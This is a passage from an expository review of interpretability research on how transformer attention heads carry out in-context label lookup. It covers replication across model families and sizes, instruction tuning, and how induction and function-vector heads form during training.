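Training can also change how well a model follows exchanged labels. Wei and colleagues found that instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow written instructions, made models worse at it. *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023) reversed this effect by training models on tasks whose labels were arbitrary symbols, so the models could learn what a label meant only from the demonstrations. The training data contained no exchanged labels, yet the models became much better at following them at every size tested. On some datasets they clearly followed the exchanged labels, while the instruction-tuned models did not do so on any dataset.

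## How far the circuits carry across models, sizes and training

Most claims that a circuit "replicates" are about its algorithm rather than its specific heads. For example, head 11 in layer 29 is one of the strongest readers in Qwen3-4B, but Llama-3.2-3B has only 28 layers, so it can't have a head in that place. It could still use different heads to run the same algorithm, which stores a class at each label token and looks labels up by class.

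Gao and Gao count a result as replicated if the same intervention has an effect with the same sign, the interval excludes zero, and intervening on random heads has almost no effect. They don't require the effects to be equally large.

### What any transformer would need

Gao and Gao expect some parts of their circuit in every transformer that does the task. One is an attention sink, since unused attention has to go somewhere. Another is the split at the label tokens, because a later head can use the class of a sentence to find its label only through the label token's key. They would consider their claim refuted if a fourth model lacked these parts. They expect training to determine which heads fill each role, how many there are, which layers they act in, and how strong the gate is.

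The parts expected in other models are less certain than this suggests. A model that stores the class at the label token and searches by class has to search through the keys, but the architecture doesn't force it to store the class there. A model could instead assemble a rule at the final position, as models seem to do for capitals, and never search by class. Finding a fourth model without class keys would refute the claim that every model uses this lookup, but not the account of Qwen.

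Gao and Gao also set the weights of a three-layer transformer by hand to check that the parts are enough. The model reproduced the lookup and the gate. With each reader's output capped, the margin grew from 0.16 nats with one reader to 2.53 nats with twenty. The design therefore works, but building it by hand doesn't show that training would produce it.

### Three families

The lookup carries over well across the three models. On new prompts with rare-word labels, changing the class of one demonstration's sentence lowered the margin by 1.80 nats in Qwen, 2.05 in SmolLM3 and 1.92 in Llama. In Gao and Gao's earlier tests, the same change seemed about ten times stronger in Qwen than in the other two. Those tests used 176 prompts for Qwen and 432 for each of the others, so a different mix of prompts may explain part of that gap.

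| | Qwen3-4B | SmolLM3-3B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader layers | 21–29 of 36 | 21–29 of 36 | 14–27 of 28 |
| Share of the effect that twenty readers carry | 60% | 105% | 45% |
| Share of the readers' effect left with the last layers held | 36% | 37% | 127% |

The last row shows that in Qwen and SmolLM3, nearly two thirds of what the readers contribute passes through the last six layers before it reaches the output. In Llama, holding the inputs to those layers fixed removes none of the readers' contribution. Some of Llama's readers are in the last layers, which leaves few layers after them to relay their contribution.

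Llama's brakes and readers are also harder to find. Gao and Gao removed each of the 288 heads in layers 16 to 27 one at a time, and no single removal changed the margin by more than 0.12 nats. But removing the 24 highest-ranked brakes together raised the margin by 1.90 nats, compared with 0.12 for random heads. Removing the 20 highest-ranked readers together lowered it by 0.56 nats. With six demonstrations instead of twelve, the effect of removing the readers was too small to detect.

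The gate replicates least well. On prompts with four different labels, a closed gate should keep the model from answering with a label, but Qwen still gives one 10 per cent of the time and Llama 67 per cent. Adding each model's own gate direction raises the margin in all three models, and removing it from the readers' queries cancels some of the gain. Earlier in the circuit, removing the duplicate-token heads weakens the repeat signal in all three, but Gao and Gao found the expected change in behaviour only in Qwen. In SmolLM3 the margin instead rose by 0.90 nats. They suggest that these heads also carry other information, which the removal destroys.

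According to the paper's summary, Llama's margin did not fall, but the paper's table gives a fall of 0.39 nats, larger than the 0.28 found in Qwen on prompts with repeated labels. The Llama figure isn't broken down by whether labels repeat, so it neither confirms nor rules out the link.

### One family at four sizes

Gao and Gao repeated the search from scratch in each of four Qwen3 base models. They removed the heads in roughly the upper half of the network one at a time. They counted a head as a reader if removing it lowered the margin and as a brake if removing it raised the margin, provided the interval excluded zero. The table gives the number of heads and the sum of their separate effects in nats. The last two columns show the effects of adding the gate direction to prompts without repeated labels and removing it from prompts with them.

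| Parameters | Readers | Brakes | Gate added | Gate removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 70 (−2.1) | 13 (+0.8) | +1.75 | −1.35 |
| 1.7 billion | 48 (−2.6) | 13 (+1.2) | +0.95 | −0.69 |
| 4 billion | 89 (−4.7) | 56 (+3.8) | +0.25 | −0.72 |
| 8 billion | 103 (−5.9) | 32 (+3.3) | +1.11 | −1.07 |

All the parts are present at 0.6 billion parameters, and the gate doesn't get steadily stronger with size. The head counts are less reliable. Even a head with no effect has about a 1 in 40 chance of an interval that lies wholly above zero. Gao and Gao tested 288 heads in each of the two smaller models, so about seven could look like brakes by chance, more than half of the 13 they found. They tested 640 heads in each of the larger models, so the counts aren't directly comparable across sizes.

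More surprisingly, some of the heads are in the same positions in different models. The two smaller models share their strongest and second-strongest brakes and nine reader positions. The 4- and 8-billion-parameter models share their five strongest readers and five strongest brakes, at the same layer and head numbers. Gao and Gao can't tell whether this overlap comes from the initial weights, the order of the training data or the task.

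The task can't explain why the same function appears under the same head number in different models. Heads in the same layer run in parallel, so renumbering them, together with their weights, wouldn't change what the model computes. If two models started from unrelated random weights, their head numbers would match only by chance. Some link between their starting weights seems much more likely, and if so, the four sizes are not independent tests.

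### Larger Gemma models and off-by-one addition

Bakalova and colleagues chose their circuits on the two-billion-parameter Gemma-2 and then ran them unchanged on the 9- and 27-billion-parameter versions. With ten demonstrations, the circuits kept at least 90 per cent of the full model's accuracy on all five tasks at both sizes. With three demonstrations, the worst case was capitalisation in the 9-billion model, where the circuit reached 81 per cent accuracy and the full model 95.

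On the past-tense task, links between demonstrations mattered more in the larger models than in the small one. Adding these links to the isolated circuit raised accuracy by only one percentage point in the small model, but from 84 to 98 per cent in the 9-billion-parameter model and from 88 to 98 per cent in the 27-billion-parameter model.

These circuits carry over to a larger model more easily than a list of heads, because the larger model can use any of its heads to connect the same parts of the prompt. Bakalova and colleagues used only the smallest model to trace the heads and test what the links carry.

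Ye and colleagues tested off-by-one addition in six models, from Llama-2 7B to the 14-billion-parameter Phi-4, using numbers up to 999 and as many as 32 demonstrations. All six managed the task to some degree and improved with more demonstrations. To search for the heads involved, they repeated the path patching they had done on Gemma-2 9B on Llama-2 7B, Llama-3 8B and Mistral 7B. They found all three groups of heads in each, though the two consolidation heads in Mistral gave weaker and less consistent signals. The mechanism therefore appears in four models from three developers, but they didn't trace it in Qwen-2.5 or Phi-4.

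### After instruction tuning

Most people use instruction-tuned models. Gao and Gao took the 189 heads they had found in base Qwen3-4B and tested the same heads in the instruction-tuned version. When only those heads were kept at the query, the margin was 0.43 nats higher than the intact model's on symbol labels and 1.29 nats higher on rare words. Both intervals include zero, so the cautious conclusion is that the heads preserved the margin rather than increased it. Keeping random heads instead lowered the margin by 0.66 and 1.15 nats, respectively.

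When the labels were ordinary words, tuning increased both the part of the margin that follows the demonstrations, from 2.87 to 7.30 nats, and the part that follows the words' meaning, from 2.52 to 6.75 nats. When the labels are swapped, the two parts nearly cancel, as they did in the base model. The 189 heads kept 79 per cent of the part that follows the demonstrations, with an interval from about 58 to 98 per cent.

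Gao and Gao conclude that tuning left the reader heads unchanged and added suppression in the heads around them. Their evidence shows that the base model's reader heads still work after tuning. But they didn't search the tuned model from scratch, so it may also have gained reader heads that the base model lacked. They also tested it only on labelled sentences, which are far from normal conversation.

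Their attempt to change the brakes by training failed. They expected training on prompts with many demonstrations to strengthen the brakes, because favouring the last label lowers accuracy on such prompts. They fine-tuned Qwen on these prompts for 400 steps, and a second copy on prompts with few demonstrations. Removing the brakes afterwards raised the margin by 1.32 and 1.44 nats, about as much as before fine-tuning. The harm from removing the readers roughly tripled in both copies. Short fine-tuning can evidently make a model depend more on its readers, but it is still unknown where the brakes come from.

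### How induction heads and FV heads form

Researchers could at first only observe the sudden appearance of induction heads, which Olsson and colleagues saw in 2022. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) intervened in the process in *What needs to go right for an induction head?* They trained a two-layer transformer to label an image of a handwritten character after seeing two labelled examples. For a while the model only guessed between the two labels in the prompt, but when induction heads formed, its accuracy jumped from 50 per cent to nearly 100.

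Researchers used a method called clamping, which fixes chosen activations throughout training, to see how the rest of the network learns when one part is already in place or never develops. They identified three subcircuits that each grow smoothly and whose interaction may cause the jump during training. One copies the label to the output, a step that earlier work had treated as easy.

The second layer of this model had eight heads, and most of them became induction heads although the task needs only one. The strongest reached 98 per cent accuracy with the others switched off, and the others reached about 98 per cent without it. When Singh and colleagues kept only one second-layer head active from the start of training, the model still learned the task, but later. Extra heads seem to speed up learning even if the finished model does not need them. This might partly explain why Qwen has about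 ninety readers, a question Gao and Gao leave open, but a two-layer model is weak evidence about a model with 36 layers.

Yin and Steinhardt tracked heads through training in seven Pythia models, an open family with published checkpoints. Induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000 and FV heads at around step 16,000. Many heads that became strong FV heads had high induction scores early on, which fell as their FV scores rose. The heads that became induction heads never had high FV scores.

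Yin and Steinhardt consider two explanations:

- Induction is a stepping stone. The model learns the simple mechanism first, and some heads then turn into FV heads because these are better at few-shot tasks. This fits the timing, but some FV heads never had high induction scores.
- FV heads combine induction with something else, and their induction scores fall only because their attention has to serve several purposes. In that case FV heads without an induction score should matter less, but removing them still does a lot of damage.

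They lean towards the first. Few-shot accuracy started to rise around when induction heads appeared, long before the FV heads did, so something else must have supported the early gains. The timing alone can't show that FV heads need induction heads to form. One could test this by using clamping to keep induction heads from forming and checking whether FV heads still appear.

### Stages between ignoring the prompt and using all of it

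Accuracy can also rise in several steps. Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Induction Heads*, trained a two-layer attention model with a small classifier on top. Each of three tasks paired 64 items with labels in its own way. A prompt showed four pairs from one task and then an item that was not among them, so copying a label couldn't solve it. The model went through three phases:

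1. It ignored the demonstrations and answered from the query item alone. Accuracy stayed at 30 to 40 per cent, about what one would expect from guessing among three tasks.
2. It also attended to the labels, but not to which item each belonged to. Accuracy was about 75 per cent.
3. The first layer joined each item to its label, the second layer read the joined pairs, and accuracy reached 100 per cent.

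It may seem odd that labels help without their items. Minegishi and colleagues worked out why for a simpler case with two tasks, in which every item has its own label and the tasks never agree. Suppose there are 11 items. The query leaves two candidate labels, one from each task. The right one can't appear in the demonstrations, because no item repeats. The wrong one can, and since the four labels shown come from the ten that aren't the answer, it appears 40 per cent of the time. The model can then rule it out. Otherwise it has to guess, so its accuracy is

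0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 70%.

Accuracies in their trained models closely matched this kind of calculation.

They connect the second phase to Min and colleagues' finding that random labels can do little harm, since a circuit that ignores how inputs and labels are paired is unaffected by wrong pairings. The resemblance is suggestive, but their model stored three fixed tasks in its weights and only had to identify which one applied, not learn a new meaning for a label like "foo". They also report that with several heads per layer, the steps in accuracy become less visible even though the circuits still change abruptly. A smooth training curve is therefore poor evidence that the circuits changed gradually.

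For the foo/bar task, Gao and Gao looked at checkpoints of the one- and seven-billion-parameter models in OLMo-2, an open model family. They report that the model's behavior develops in a fixed order. The model first copies repeated labels, then learns to withhold a label when none repeats, and finally matches by class.

| | OLMo-2 1B | OLMo-2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Copies repeated labels | From the first checkpoint | From the first checkpoint |
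| Withholds when none repeats | Between 315 and 839 billion tokens | By the first checkpoint (42 billion) |
| Matches by class | Never | By 630 billion tokens |

In the small model, withholding appears after copying, and in the large model, class matching appears after both. Gao and Gao inferred the full order by combining these results, which came from thirty prompts per checkpoint. The order is plausible, but neither model shows all three stages appearing one after another.

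Their measure of class matching uses prompts in which every label appears once, so a model whose readers worked only with several matching demonstrations would fail it. The one-billion model may therefore have weak readers that this test misses. Its size can't fully explain its failure, because the smaller Qwen3-0.6B has readers. In the trained one-billion model, the share of prompts without repeats that received a label rose from 17 to 73 per cent when the duplicate-token heads were removed, which also doesn't fit their account.

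Pythia-1.4B was at chance on this task at all six checkpoints tested, yet Yin and Steinhardt found unusually high FV scores in a Pythia model of that size. Strong FV heads evidently don't guarantee that a model can look up arbitrary labels by class, which is further reason to think these are separate abilities.

### Training a gate into a small model

To see what makes a gate form, Gao and Gao trained a four-layer transformer with 3.4 million parameters from scratch. Each "sentence" was three invented words that shared exactly one hidden class, and each prompt had two to six demonstrations with newly drawn labels. The model learned the task and developed one or two reader heads, but it formed no gate, whether all the training prompts had repeated labels or only half did. It did equally well on prompts with and without repeated labels, and no direction at the final position reliably separated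 the two kinds.

In these prompts, looking up the label was always correct, so training never rewarded a model for not doing it. Gao and Gao therefore changed the training data so that when no label repeated, the correct answer was a random label that didn't appear among the demonstrations, which made any copied label wrong. Four of five runs learned this version of the task. The table shows their margins in nats before and after Gao and Gao pushed the final position along the direction that separates the two kinds of prompt. The results of a random push are in brackets.

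| Run | Labels repeat | Pushed towards "no repeat" | No repeats | Pushed towards "repeat" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup always right | 8.8 | 8.9 (8.8) | 8.8 | 8.7 (8.7) |
| Lookup penalised, A | 9.1 | 0.7 (7.0) | 1.8 | 1.8 (1.5) |
| Lookup penalised, B | 9.0 | 1.1 (5.8) | 2.3 | 8.0 (1.8) |
| Lookup penalised, C | 8.7 | 8.1 (7.1) | 2.0 | 4.0 (0.9) |
| Lookup penalised, D | 8.7 | 7.3 (8.2) | 2.0 | 2.9 (1.9) |

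The models from all four penalised runs respond very differently to the two kinds of prompt. The push along the direction works well both ways only in run B and does little either way in run D, so the direction is at best part of the gate.

Gao and Gao conclude that a gate forms if and only if training penalises lookup on prompts without repeats. The comparison supports this conclusion for the small model but is less informative about Qwen, because the new training data rewarded the small model for distinguishing prompts with repeats from those without, so some internal signal had to develop. Training on ordinary text may have a similar effect, since most text with arrows or colons isn't a list of demonstrations, but nobody has measured how often copying a label that appears only once would be a mistake in ordinary text.

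### Where the evidence stops

Gao and Gao's account covers the classification of short sentences, mostly into two classes, with up to twelve demonstrations. Bakalova and colleagues chose tasks on which their smallest model was already at least 88 per cent accurate, and preferred Gemma-2 partly because six other models of similar size did worse. Both choices make circuits easier to trace but favour cases in which the model has one reliable method, whereas a model that gets a task right half the time may be mixing several.

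The recent evidence is also limited. Gao and Gao's paper is a preprint, another central source from 2026 is a workshop paper, and none of the studies described here independently repeats Gao and Gao's experiments. Gao and Gao tested three model families, which helps check whether their results depend on the model, but they wrote the prompts, chose the head sets and ran the code for all three.

Some causal tests cover much larger models. Yang and colleagues found heads for repeating a word in a 70-billion-parameter Llama. Yin and Steinhardt cite a study by Bansal and colleagues (2023) in which removing induction heads from a 66-billion-parameter model hurt few-shot accuracy. That study didn't control for the overlap between induction heads and FV heads, so it can't show which function the model lost.

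The evidence has a bigger gap for prompts with dozens or hundreds of demonstrations. Each reader's total attention to the matching labels barely grew between twelve and eighteen demonstrations. If that total stays fixed on much longer prompts, extra demonstrations can't make a reader copy the right label more strongly. Any further gain in accuracy would then have to come from something else, such as less noise in the average over labels, better representations of the later demonstrations, or heads that play little part with twelve demonstrations.
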